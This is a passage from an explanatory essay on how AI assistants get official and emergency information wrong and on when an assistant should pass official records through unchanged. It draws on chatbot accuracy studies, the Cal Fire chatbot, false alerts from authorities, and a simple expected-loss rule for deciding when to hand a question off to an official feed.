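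Tests of AI assistants on consumer and government questions have found many answers that leave out conditions. The consumer group Which? found that Copilot described a full refund as guaranteed whenever a flight is cancelled or delayed, though passengers are not always entitled to one. Meta's assistant gave the wrong timings and amounts for delay compensation. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but the requirement applies only to people who travel on a visa, and UK residents don't need a visa.

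For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checkers at Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, which widens the area as in the polygon example.

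Part of the danger is that models answer too readily and at too much length. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models on 22,066 questions, with reference answers, built from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. The models rarely declined to answer, wrote long replies and varied a lot in accuracy. Every extra sentence gives a model another chance to add something that the official page doesn't contain. The Open Data Institute, which led the work, recommends keeping answers close to authoritative sources and being open about uncertainty.

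But the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study also lists refusing a legitimate question as an error.

### Wrong source or wrong retelling

An AI assistant can give a wrong answer by using the wrong source or by misstating the right one. The EBU and BBC found both errors. Copilot relied on an outdated source when it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, since the BBC article it used was from 2006. Gemini misstated the right source when it wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited gave fentanyl trafficking as the reason for the tariffs.

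The source is probably the bigger problem. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, in six regions and languages. The chatbots got about 12% of the answers wrong (1,497 of 12,600), and the best one was right 95.6% of the time.

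Suzgun and Zou used three language models to sort the errors by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot failed to find anything relevant enough. In another 33%, it found a page on the same subject with different facts. For example, according to a BBC Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot instead found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always picked the correct answer.

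Structured feeds help because an assistant that calls the weather office's feed doesn't need a search engine to find the right page. But writing a summary is much harder than picking an answer from a list. When the researchers removed the answer options and had the chatbots answer in free text, accuracy dropped by 16–17 percentage points.

Mistakes in the question also made the chatbots less reliable. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, while Grok 4 kept 70%. People in an emergency often get details wrong in their questions. A resident might ask when the evacuation order for Alder Creek ends, though the weather office has issued only a warning. If the assistant replies "8:30 p.m.", it has taken a real time from the record and applied it to an order that doesn't exist.

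A single reply can combine a bad source with a bad retelling. In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride asked chatbots about a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu, California, on 12 September 2024. The answers were accurate when the question gave the magnitude and date. When the question mentioned only "the Malibu earthquake" and asked for lessons, ChatGPT used a false report from a news-like website and described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake on 15 March 2024 that never happened. It then offered a concrete beach house that had survived a wildfire in 2025 as a lesson in earthquake safety. Claude replied that it did not have enough information.

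To isolate errors made in retelling, researchers have to give the model the correct text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did this with research papers in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checking whether each of 4,900 summaries from 10 models made a broader claim than the original. They looked for three kinds of change: dropping a quantity ("75% of patients" becomes "patients"), moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

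ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the request. Asking for accuracy didn't help. The table gives the share of summaries that contained a broad claim when three models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
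|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

These figures measure how broad a claim is, not whether it is false. "The drug reduces pain" counts as broader than "the drug reduced pain", and both may be true. The models are now old, and summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly in breadth from the original abstracts. But in a comparison on full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

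Giving a model the right alert record doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. "In this trial" limits a medical finding much as a polygon limits a flood warning, and a model that drops the first may well drop the second. Peters and Chin-Yee's results also suggest that a developer can't rely on an instruction such as "be accurate" to prevent these omissions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, helped more. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7.

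### The case for rewriting

Official text is not always clear enough for an assistant to simply show it, and a warning that people can't understand may protect them no better than a wrong one. Bittle reports that emergency managers write in jargon and leave out important information.

Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example alert for an imaginary county where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. Its main instruction is "All persons in ERZ must initiate SIP protocols immediately." SIP means "shelter in place", or stay indoors. The alert also tells people not to evacuate, but a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation won't know what to do instead. The ERZ is an emergency zone that the alert describes as two numbered sectors, "generally" north of one highway and west of another.

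A language model could turn this into: "Ammonia is leaking from a derailed train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of Interstate 49, go indoors now and stay there. Do not try to leave the area." Far more people could act on that. But it omits the word "generally", so someone just across the interstate may conclude that they are safe. A model might also add "close your windows", which is common advice for a gas leak but is not in the alert. Even so, the rewritten version is clearly better for most people in the zone.

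The argument for translation is stronger still, because an exact alert is useless to someone who can't read its language. Official templates in 13 languages will help in the United States from 2028, but speakers of other languages will still need a translation. That translation may contain mistakes, like the "red shorts" in OASIS's sample alert. For someone who would otherwise understand nothing, it is probably still worth having, especially if the original is shown next to it so that a neighbour or relative can check the translation.

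Some officials already use generative AI. Most emergency agencies don't let their staff use it, according to Bittle, but experts such as Laura Myers of the University of Alabama think its use is already widespread. If officials publish material like the inaccurate "sting jet" graphic, an assistant may retell information that another model has already distorted.

With good instructions, models can write useful warnings. In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce more than 400,000 messages for 13 kinds of crisis from archived US alerts and descriptions of violent attacks. About 100,000 of the messages follow expert guidance on tone and official safety advice, and the rest are deliberately flawed versions for training. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the good messages, found wrong advice in five (0.5%), and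 made minor edits to another 38.

That result is encouraging, but the experts were asked to flag and edit problem messages, not to check every place and time against the original alert. One of the paper's examples began as a notice about landslides, with the bluffs around Mukilteo in Washington State at particular risk. The model split the notice into a series of events and wrote a message for each. The first message describes saturated ground across western Washington, with advice to stay alert for updates, but doesn't mention landslides or Mukilteo. It may be accurate, but a family living below the bluffs would not learn from it that they were in particular danger. The researchers had also told the model to leave out links, so the message gives the family no way to reach the original notice.

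There are safer ways to get plain language. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) provides tested statements about the effects of each hazard and what people should do, so that officials can assemble a phone alert quickly. An assistant could choose from such a list instead of writing its own instructions. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which fixed rules trigger an alert from live data, so the language model writes the message but doesn't decide whether to warn.

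Ratings of credibility or quality can't settle whether rewriting works, because people may like a message without understanding it. In research on a multilingual alert chatbot at the University of Texas, people often found AI-written messages more credible than human ones, according to Texas Connect (2025). That credibility helps when the message is right, but people also tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, cited in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A comprehension test would show people either the official alert or the rewritten one, then ask them whether they were in the affected area, when the danger would end and what they should do.

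Rewriting official information is safest for general advice that changes slowly. Stanley and colleagues also asked chatbots how to deal with an earthquake. The answers were highly accurate and generally thorough, and drew on sources such as the Red Cross and the US Geological Survey. They did not take the user's location into account, but advice to drop, cover and hold on doesn't depend on it.

### Which fields tolerate paraphrase

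A model can safely reword part of the record if no reasonable choice of words would change what the user does. Most of the coded fields fail this test, so the assistant's software should insert their values unchanged or convert them by fixed rules.

| Part of the record | May the model reword it? | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, status and message type | No | Copy the issuer's name; let code check the rest |
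| Times | No | Let code convert them to local time, and label what each one means |
| Area | No | Show the official description and a map |
| Urgency, severity and certainty | No | Use one approved phrase for each code |
| Measurements and amounts | No | Copy them with their units |
| Instruction | No | Copy it; put any explanation or translation beside it |
| Event name | Only as an addition | Keep the official name, then explain it |
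| Description of the hazard | Yes | Copy the places and numbers within it |
| Background and general safety advice | Yes | Keep it separate from the alert |

The instruction is the hardest part to retell because it is often the part that most needs rewriting, as the ammonia alert shows, and the part where a wrong word can do the most harm. Showing both the original and the rewrite makes the reply longer, but it gives the user plain wording along with the authority's own text.

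The same test works for other official data. If a drug label warns against use by people with "severe kidney disease", dropping "severe" may scare off patients who need the drug, while changing "do not use" to "use with caution" may harm those who should avoid it. Similarly, US agencies distinguish money they have committed (obligations) from money they have paid out (outlays). An assistant that reports a year's obligations as what the agency "spent" can give the wrong answer even if it copies the figure exactly.

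## Which source counts as authoritative, and what happens when it is wrong

Copying a record exactly protects the user only if the right body issued the record. At Alder Creek, the sheriff decides whether Creek Road is open, so an assistant can't answer that question from the weather office's warning, even if it copies the warning exactly.

For a handoff, the authoritative source is the body with the legal or institutional duty to issue a fact, together with the channel it uses to issue that fact. People also call a source "authoritative" when it has the best access to the facts or a good record of being right. The same body often meets all three criteria, but not always. A farmer beside Creek Road may see the water rise before the sheriff hears of it, and a private forecaster may have predicted the last ten floods better than the weather office did, but neither of them can close the road.

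How authoritative an official source is depends on the kind of fact. Officials make some facts true by declaring them. If the sheriff closes Creek Road after misjudging the water, the road is still closed. The issuer's record is nearly conclusive for facts like this. But whether the creek will flood tonight doesn't depend on what anyone declares, so the official record is only evidence, though often very good evidence. A flood warning involves both kinds of fact. It is in force because the office issued it, but the flood it predicts may not happen.

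### The Cal Fire chatbot

The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) coordinates the state's response to wildfires. In May 2025 it added a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE to its website. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "near-real-time emergency information" in its launch announcement, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), with answers drawn from content already on Cal Fire's site.

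Reporters tested the chatbot about a month later for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*. It correctly listed the active fires and answered basic questions about the agency. But when they asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, it said the fire was 50% contained, citing the "latest" update, from 10 June. (Containment is the share of a fire's edge that crews have enclosed with a line they expect to hold.) That update was six days old, and the true figure was 85%. The chatbot also couldn't tell users about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes answered "law enforcement" and sometimes said it didn't know.

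The two failures have different causes. Cal Fire was a suitable source for containment, but the chatbot used an old copy of the agency's information. The Markup did not count the answer as incorrect, presumably because it included the date of the information, but a reader who trusted the word "latest" would still have been misled. The old figure made this fire look worse than it was, but if a fire had since broken through its lines, a six-day-old figure would have made it look less serious than it was.

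Cal Fire doesn't make most evacuation decisions, so a fresher copy of its figures would not have helped. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that users could reasonably expect an answer about evacuations. For a fire with no orders, he suggested the reply "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident." That reply is safe only if the chatbot has checked a current record of evacuation orders in that county. If it has checked only a Cal Fire page that doesn't list them, the reply could falsely reassure someone who has been ordered to leave a fast-moving fire.

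### Who can order an evacuation in California

Local officials are generally the authoritative source, but the law is not clear-cut. The main provision, reproduced in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 409.5* (2024), allows police officers, sheriffs' officers, the Highway Patrol and several other groups to close an area that a disaster has made dangerous. Those other groups include Cal Fire employees whom the state has designated as peace officers. Anyone who knowingly enters the closed area without permission, and stays after receiving notice to leave, commits a misdemeanor.

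A newer provision, *California Government Code § 8593.11* (Counsel Stack, 2025), uses a different list, defining an evacuation order for its own purposes as one from the governor, a county emergency management official, a county sheriff, a police chief or a fire marshal. In San Diego, the incident commander, or a joint command when several agencies respond, chooses between an evacuation order and the milder evacuation warning (City of San Diego, 2025). CAL FIRE's incident map now describes an evacuation order as "an order by law enforcement to leave immediately".

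The rules for ending an order are even less clear. *California Mass Evacuation Laws*, a summary by lawyers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found no rule in state law on who may lift an evacuation order or how long one can last. The summary is several years old, but it suggests that, by default, an assistant shouldn't assume an order has lapsed just because a day has passed or the fire is mostly contained. It needs a notice from the officials running the evacuation.

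An assistant can't easily work through all this law for each question, and it doesn't need to. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already gathers the counties' evacuation zones into one public feed, the *California Evacuation Aggregation Layer*, which software can query directly. The feed dates from September 2024, more than seven months before the chatbot's launch. Cal OES doesn't issue the orders in the feed, but it makes them easier to access by copying the data from the bodies responsible for them.

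The aggregation layer updates every ten minutes, and some zones may be missing for about a minute while it rebuilds, so a program could query an incomplete list up to a tenth of the time. It also covers only the counties that share their data. A sister feed, Cal OES's *California Active Evacuation Zones* (2021), updates every five minutes with a gap of about ten seconds. The aggregation layer defines the status "normal" as no active public safety incidents, while the sister feed defines it as "no current knowledge" of any, which more accurately describes what a feed can establish.

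The existence of this data supports the sharpest criticism of the chatbot. *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that Cal Fire started by asking how to use generative AI when it should have asked what residents needed. It recommends that the agency instead publish containment figures as soon as crews report them, display evacuation data from county systems, and write one vetted page on what to pack. Displaying the county data would be a handoff to an official source. The think tank's account of the motive is weaker, since it blames Governor Newsom's 2023 executive order on generative AI, and Cal Fire told The Markup that the chatbot was independent of that order.

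Opus Research, an analyst firm that follows conversational AI, defended the project. It accepted that the outdated containment figure was a critical issue, but thought the coverage was out of proportion and that better planning and testing could solve the flaws. It also credited Cal Fire with reaching people in many languages. Opus Research is right about some of the flaws. The chatbot listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag", which a longer set of test questions would have caught. Testing would also have exposed the gap on evacuations, but filling it required the counties' data.

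Ask CAL FIRE would probably have worked best if it had explained in Vietnamese or Spanish what an evacuation order means, then shown the county's record for the user's zone.

### Official feeds outside emergencies

Most official data is less urgent than an evacuation order, but the question of who issues it still comes up. These examples are from the US.

| Question | Issuer | Machine-readable format | Speed of change |
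|---|---|---|---|
| What are the warnings on this prescription drug's label? | The manufacturer, under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | Structured Product Labeling, a form of XML | Months or years |
| Is this runway closed? | The Federal Aviation Administration, often on an airport's report | Aviation notices (NOTAMs), as coded text or XML | Minutes or hours |
| Is my bus running? | The transit agency | GTFS Realtime, a compact binary format | Seconds or minutes |
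| Is there a recall on this toy? | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, usually with the maker | JSON or XML | New recalls most weeks |
| Is this act a federal crime? | Congress | XML edition of the US Code | When a new law takes effect |
| What is the unemployment rate? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | JSON | Monthly, with later revisions |

The organization that publishes a record is often not the one that issued it. The National Library of Medicine hosts drug labels on its DailyMed website but doesn't write them. If a label has an error, the manufacturer and the FDA have to fix it. An assistant that credits the library with a dosage warning is wrongly treating two organizations as one, much as the Alder Creek summary did with the weather office and the sheriff.

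Unofficial copies can also be out of date. Justia, which publishes California's statutes, warns that its text may not be the most recent version and tells readers to check official sources. A month-old copy is usually good enough for a section of law that changes every few years, but useless for a bus feed. The assistant should therefore limit the age of the copies it uses according to how quickly the source changes, and enforce that limit more strictly when an error would have worse consequences.

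Some subjects have several official sources. In the US, different authorities handle recalls of toys, cars, medicines and meat, so searching the Consumer Product Safety Commission's feed can't show that a car has no recall. A statistic can also have more than one correct official value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its monthly job figures as more employers report, so an answer about job growth in March needs the release date as well as the number.

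### One official voice for weather warnings

Weather services have thought about authority longer than AI companies have, and have mostly settled on one official issuer for each country's warnings. WMO's *Behind every warning lies the pivotal role of observation and forecasting* calls national weather and water services "the official and authoritative providers" of early warnings for hazards such as storms and floods. In 2019 WMO's members adopted the Geneva Declaration, asking governments to safeguard and strengthen that authoritative voice, as WMO reported at the time.

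The case for a single issuer of warnings is that people have little time to act. A family with 20 minutes before a flood can't usefully compare two warnings with different boundaries. If they receive one instruction to leave and another to wait, they may spend those minutes looking for a third source. A single issuer will sometimes be wrong, but everyone at least receives the same instruction, and emergency crews can plan around it.

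In the United States, others can still comment and advise alongside the official source. A commenter on a draft National Weather Service policy objected to the phrase "single official voice", writing that it would seriously intrude on freedom of speech if it restricted private companies' own forecasts. The agency replied that one official voice was vital for life-threatening situations, but that it did not mean to discourage private firms from giving comments and advice. Private companies carry many of the warnings to the public. The American Meteorological Society's *Best Practices for the Dissemination of Weather Warnings to the Public* asks them to relay official warnings promptly and for the same area the agency chose. Users may filter out warnings they don't need. An assistant could easily relay official warnings in the same way.

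Japan goes much further. Article 23 of the *Meteorological Service Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1952) bars anyone but the Japan Meteorological Agency from issuing warnings of weather hazards, tsunamis, storm surges, high waves or floods, apart from exceptions set by Cabinet order. The Act defines a warning as a forecast made to warn that a serious disaster may occur. Article 13 requires the agency to issue suitable warnings to the public. When the agency notifies the national broadcaster, NHK, of a warning, NHK must broadcast it immediately.

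Private forecasting is legal in Japan with a licence. Companies that predict the weather must employ certified forecasters to make the predictions. Licensees generally may not issue warnings themselves, but Article 20 requires all of them to try to pass the agency's relevant warnings to their users quickly.

These rules can apply to companies abroad. Under the Japan Meteorological Agency's March 2026 guidance on foreign forecasters, *外国法人等が予報業務を行う場合における気象業務法の適用に関する考え方*, a foreign company needs a licence and a representative in Japan if it clearly intends its forecasts for people there. Signs of that intent include offering the service in Japanese, taking payment in yen, using Japanese regional names, installing the service on phones sold in Japan, and displaying the agency's own warnings next to the forecasts.

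The guidance gives no example of a chatbot. A forecasting service in this sense makes predictions repeatedly, whether or not on a schedule. An assistant that shows the agency's flood warning is clearly relaying it. But if the assistant uses river levels to predict that a user's street will flood by six o'clock, and does the same for thousands of other users, its operator could struggle to explain why that isn't forecasting. In Japan, an assistant that composes its own answer when a record exists may therefore create a legal risk as well as the risk of being wrong.

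### When the official source is wrong

One objection to deferring to official sources is that officials make mistakes, some of them serious. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false state alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Federal investigators found that an employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but it didn't send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

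An assistant that deferred to the alert would have spread the false alarm. To avoid that, it would have had to reject the alert at 8:08, when the only evidence against it was that missile attacks are extremely rare. Gemini seems to have dismissed the Kamchatka tsunami alert as a test on much the same grounds, and it was wrong. An assistant can't tell a false alert from a true one by how unlikely the event seems, because nearly every serious alert warns of something unlikely.

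An assistant could have done better by continuing to watch the official channel. The Hawaii agency cancelled the alert in the warning system about five minutes after sending it, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. Software that acted on the cancellation could have withdrawn the alert about half an hour before the correction reached phones, and could have added the agency's denial at 8:20.

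On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, with several large wildfires burning, Los Angeles County sent a genuine evacuation warning to the wrong area. Officials had meant it for residents near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, but it went to phones across the county of about 10 million people. The message referred only to "your area", so recipients couldn't tell that it was a mistake. The county sent a correction soon afterwards. A later investigation by Congressman Robert Garcia's office found that an official had drawn the right boundary, but that software made by Genasys had not passed it to the federal alert system, possibly because of a network fault.

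A second official record would have helped here. The county's evacuation zones were public, and someone in Long Beach, some 40 miles from the fire, could have checked whether their zone was under a warning. An assistant could show both the alert and the zone's status, point out that they conflict, and tell the user to treat the alert as real until the county clears it up. Some people would spend an hour packing needlessly, but dismissing the alert because of the map could do far more harm if the map was out of date.

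Officials can also fail to issue an alert when one is needed. Two nights earlier, the Eaton Fire had reached Altadena, a suburb of Los Angeles. Western Altadena received no evacuation order until about 3:25 a.m., some nine hours after the fire started, and almost all of the people the fire killed died there. During those hours, an assistant could have accurately told residents that their street had no evacuation order, but anyone who stayed because of that answer could have died. An assistant should not imply that a street is safe because it has no evacuation order, and it should tell anyone who can see flames to leave.

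Sometimes the authority issues the right alert, but the alert doesn't appear on its official channels. After a magnitude 7.5 earthquake near the Kuril Islands in March 2020, the tsunami center put Hawaii under a brief watch. The watch was missing from the center's old website, which the National Weather Service had discontinued a month before. According to Insurance Journal, the old address had been redirecting visitors to tsunami.gov, but the redirect expired on the day of the earthquake. The watch was also missing from tsunami.gov at first, and appeared there within an hour, after staff in Alaska changed a router setting. Ryan Ozawa, a civic technology advocate in Hawaii, found no watch on the old site or the center's Twitter account. The watch was over by the time he found accurate information.

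The Weather Service's Honolulu forecast office did publish the watch. An assistant that checked only the center's old address would have found nothing, but it could have found the alert by also checking the forecast office. So a developer has to maintain the list of official channels as carefully as the list of official bodies, and include a backup channel for the most dangerous hazards.

These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they can't show how often official alerts are wrong. But an assistant would not have done better in any of them by composing an answer from memory. The useful corrections all came from other official records or from what people could see for themselves.

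### When the authority itself is in dispute

The issuer of a false missile alert wants to correct the error. It is harder to know what to do when an official body stands by a statement that most experts reject.

For years, the CDC's website stated that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency changed the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk and a note explaining that it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he had ordered the change.

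The argument for the new wording is that failing to find a link does not prove that none exists. Researchers have concentrated on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and on thimerosal, a preservative. There is less evidence on some other infant vaccines. In 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine judged the evidence inadequate to determine whether the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines cause autism.

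Critics, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that no study can rule out every possible effect, so this standard would cast doubt on almost any product. They also pointed to the large amount of evidence against a link. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no higher rate of autism among those who had the MMR vaccine. Another Danish study, of 1.2 million children, found no link between autism and the aluminium in childhood vaccines. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research and again found no causal link. The critics have a much stronger case. The CDC is right about the limits of proof, but those limits are not evidence that vaccines cause autism, and large studies that could have detected a substantial effect did not find one.

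Whether an official source is authoritative depends on whether the question is about what the source has declared or about the world. "What is the CDC's position on vaccines and autism?" is a question about a declaration, and only the CDC's current page can answer it. An assistant that recited the old page from memory would misstate that position, even if the old page's science was good. "Do vaccines cause autism?" is a question about the world. The CDC has a duty to inform the public about it and good access to data, but publishing an answer doesn't make it true, so a handoff to the CDC's page alone answers this question badly.

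The developer has three main options for a contested claim.

| Option | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the designated body | The rule is predictable, and the company doesn't have to judge the science | The body's errors and political changes reach every user at once |
| Show the disagreement | Users can see who holds which view and why | The answer is longer, and a lopsided dispute can look even |
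| Prefer another body | The answer can be more accurate | The company must choose the body and defend the choice, and may choose badly |

Assistants should defer to the authority by default on declared facts, even when the authority has acted foolishly. If an official closes a road for a bad reason, drivers still need to know that it is closed. In an emergency, the user may also not have time to consider a disagreement.

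For a scientific question with no deadline, showing the disagreement is usually better, as long as the assistant also describes the weight of the evidence. On vaccines and autism, a fair reply would give the CDC's current position and its reason, then explain that large studies have found no link and that other major health bodies have concluded there is none. Listing only the two positions would look neutral but omit the most useful fact, how much research supports each.

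Companies should be most cautious about replacing the official source with another body. If a company replaces the CDC with the World Health Organization after one disputed page, its next substitution may merely reflect the politics of its staff, or of the government it fears most. It can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what would justify a switch, such as the official body changing its position without new evidence while a broad consensus of independent expert bodies disagrees. It should apply the same test whichever party is in power, and still show users what the official body currently states.

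## Deciding when to stop composing an answer

Sometimes an assistant does better to compose an answer even when it can reach the right official feed. If someone asks what a flood warning means, they need an explanation, which the weather office's feed doesn't contain. The feed's record is needed when someone asks whether a warning is in force at Alder Creek. A developer can separate these cases by comparing the expected loss from composing an answer with the expected loss from handing off, which also shows which quantities to estimate.

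### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that a composed answer is wrong in a way that could change what the user does, and q the chance that the feed is wrong or unreachable. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer and c the loss from handing off, which covers the delay, the effort of reading an official record, and the users who never follow a link.

Composing has an expected cost of pL, and handing off has an expected cost of qL + c. The assistant should therefore hand off when pL is greater than qL + c, which rearranges to

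(p − q)L > c

Solving for p gives a threshold of q + c/L. The units of c and L are arbitrary because only their ratio affects the result. The numbers below are illustrative and use c = 2 and q = 0.001.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Hand off when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is my street under an evacuation order? | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Which day does the hunting season open? | 100 | 0.021 |
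| Roughly how much did this agency spend last year? | 5 | 0.401 |

The assistant should hand off the evacuation question if more than three in 1,000 of its composed answers would be wrong, and the casual spending question only if more than two in five would be. If a wrong answer is no worse than a handoff, the assistant should never hand off.

As L grows, the threshold falls towards q but never below it, so high stakes don't justify handing off to a feed that fails more often than the assistant does. But this assumes that a wrong feed and an unreachable one are equally harmful, which they usually aren't. Suppose a feed is wrong once in 10,000 requests and unreachable once in 20. With L = 1,000, the simple rule gives a threshold of about 0.052. If the assistant admits that it couldn't reach the feed, and the harm of being left without an answer is only 20, the expected loss from a handoff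 is 0.1 + 1 + 2 = 3.1. The threshold then drops to 0.0031, so the feed is worth using even when the assistant is much less likely to be wrong.

The rule also applies when the assistant has already fetched the record and is choosing whether to show it or rewrite it. Let e be the chance that rewriting introduces a material error. A rewritten answer is wrong if the record was wrong or the rewriting was, so p is q + e(1 − q), and the rule becomes approximately eL > c. With L = 1,000 and c = 2, the assistant should show the record if rewriting introduces a material error more than once in 500 times. The EBU and BBC found a 20% rate of significant accuracy problems, which is a hundred times higher. However, that rate includes errors from bad sources, and news stories are harder to retell than a single dated record.

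### Separate costs for false reassurance and false alarm

Denying a real flood warning is usually much worse than inventing one, so the two errors need separate costs. Let R be the cost of a false reassurance and A the cost of a false alarm. Let r and a be the chances that a composed answer makes each error, and r′ and a′ the chances that the feed does. The assistant should hand off when

(r − r′)R + (a − a′)A > c

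Suppose the loss is R = 1,000 for a missed warning and A = 10 for a false alarm, and a warning is in force 2% of the times someone asks. An assistant with no feed that always replies "no warning" is right 98% of the time, but its expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 per question. An assistant that always raises the alarm is right only 2% of the time, but its expected loss is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. Ranking the two by overall accuracy would therefore favor the worse one. Handing off to a feed that misses a warning once in 1,000 questions has an expected loss of about 3, lower than either.

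Without a feed, the assistant minimizes expected loss by raising the alarm whenever the chance of a warning exceeds A/(R + A), which is about 1% here. People near the creek would then hear an alarm almost every time they asked. Rewording the answer can't fix this, because the assistant doesn't know whether a warning is in effect.

The value of A is hard to estimate because it includes any harm from people learning to ignore the assistant. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) cites mixed research on this. In one study, a US county's rate of false alarms predicted how its residents responded to warnings. A survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States suggested that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. But A can't be zero if false alarms are very common. In Fadurudeen's tests, a model with access to alert data but only neutral instructions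 raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases with no alert.

### Conditions that favour a handoff

A developer can rarely measure p for every question, but can look for features that raise or lower the quantities in the rule.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| The fact changes fast | Raises p, because the assistant's information goes out of date |
| The exact value matters | Raises p, because a near miss counts as an error |
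| The answer depends on place | Raises p, because a true answer for one place can be false for another |
| An error is costly | Raises L |
| A usable feed exists | Lowers q and c |

If no usable feed exists, the assistant can't hand off to one, even when the other four conditions are met. Usable feeds are often missing, since many weather services share no CAP alerts through WMO's site. The assistant may still be able to direct the user to a telephone line or a local office.

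Handing off can be right even when some of the other conditions don't hold. A dosage limit on a drug label changes slowly and is the same throughout a country, but the exact number matters and an error could be serious. The boiling point of water at sea level is also an exact value, but it never changes and appears thousands of times in every model's training data, so p is close to zero.

The effect of speed can be estimated with a formula that Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used to score how likely a fact is to have changed. If a fact changes ρ times a year on average and the assistant's information is t years old, the chance of at least one change is

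1 − e^(−ρt)

If a wildfire containment figure changes once a day on average, a six-day-old figure, like the one Cal Fire's chatbot gave, has a 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8%, chance of having changed. If a manufacturer revises a drug label every two years on average, nine-month-old information has a 31% chance of being out of date, though many revisions won't affect the line the user asked about.

A developer can also rearrange the formula to find the maximum age for a stored copy. To keep the chance of a change below 0.003, the assistant can store the containment figure for just over four minutes and the drug label for about two days. The formula assumes that changes happen at random and at a steady rate. But fire agencies often update their figures at set times, and a developer who knows the schedule should use that instead.

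### Three hard cases

In the rule, p should be the error rate among the questions people ask, not among all hours. Suppose flood warnings are in force at Alder Creek for 0.2% of all hours. Using that figure for p gives (0.002 − 0.001) × 1,000 = 1, which is less than 2, so the assistant would answer "no" without checking. But people ask about floods mostly when it is raining hard or a neighbour has mentioned a warning, so "no" is wrong more often than 0.2% of the time. If it is wrong for 2% of questions, the left side of the rule is 19 and the assistant should check. It can't make an exception for quiet days, when "no" is almost certainly right, because it has to check to know that a day is quiet.

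An assistant should compose an answer to a general preparedness question such as "What should I keep at home in case of a flood?", which is similar to the earthquake advice that Stanley and colleagues tested. If 2% of such answers contain a material error and the loss from an error is 20, the left side of the rule is only 0.38. Sending this person to an alert feed would be over-deferral because the feed has nothing on the subject.

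Questions that mix advice with current status are harder to handle, such as "We're camping by Alder Creek tonight. What should we pack, and is it likely to flood?" The assistant can apply the rule to each part, composing the packing list and handing off the flood question to the official feed. But it has to check for a flood warning before it writes the list, because a warning would change the advice from "bring waterproof boots" to "don't camp there".

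Even if the campers ask only what to pack, a cheerful list implies that the trip is safe. Fadurudeen found that all the false reassurance in the tests was implied in this way, and no reply explicitly denied that an alert existed. An assistant should therefore check for alerts whenever a request involves a place, a time and a possible hazard, even if the user doesn't ask about warnings.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

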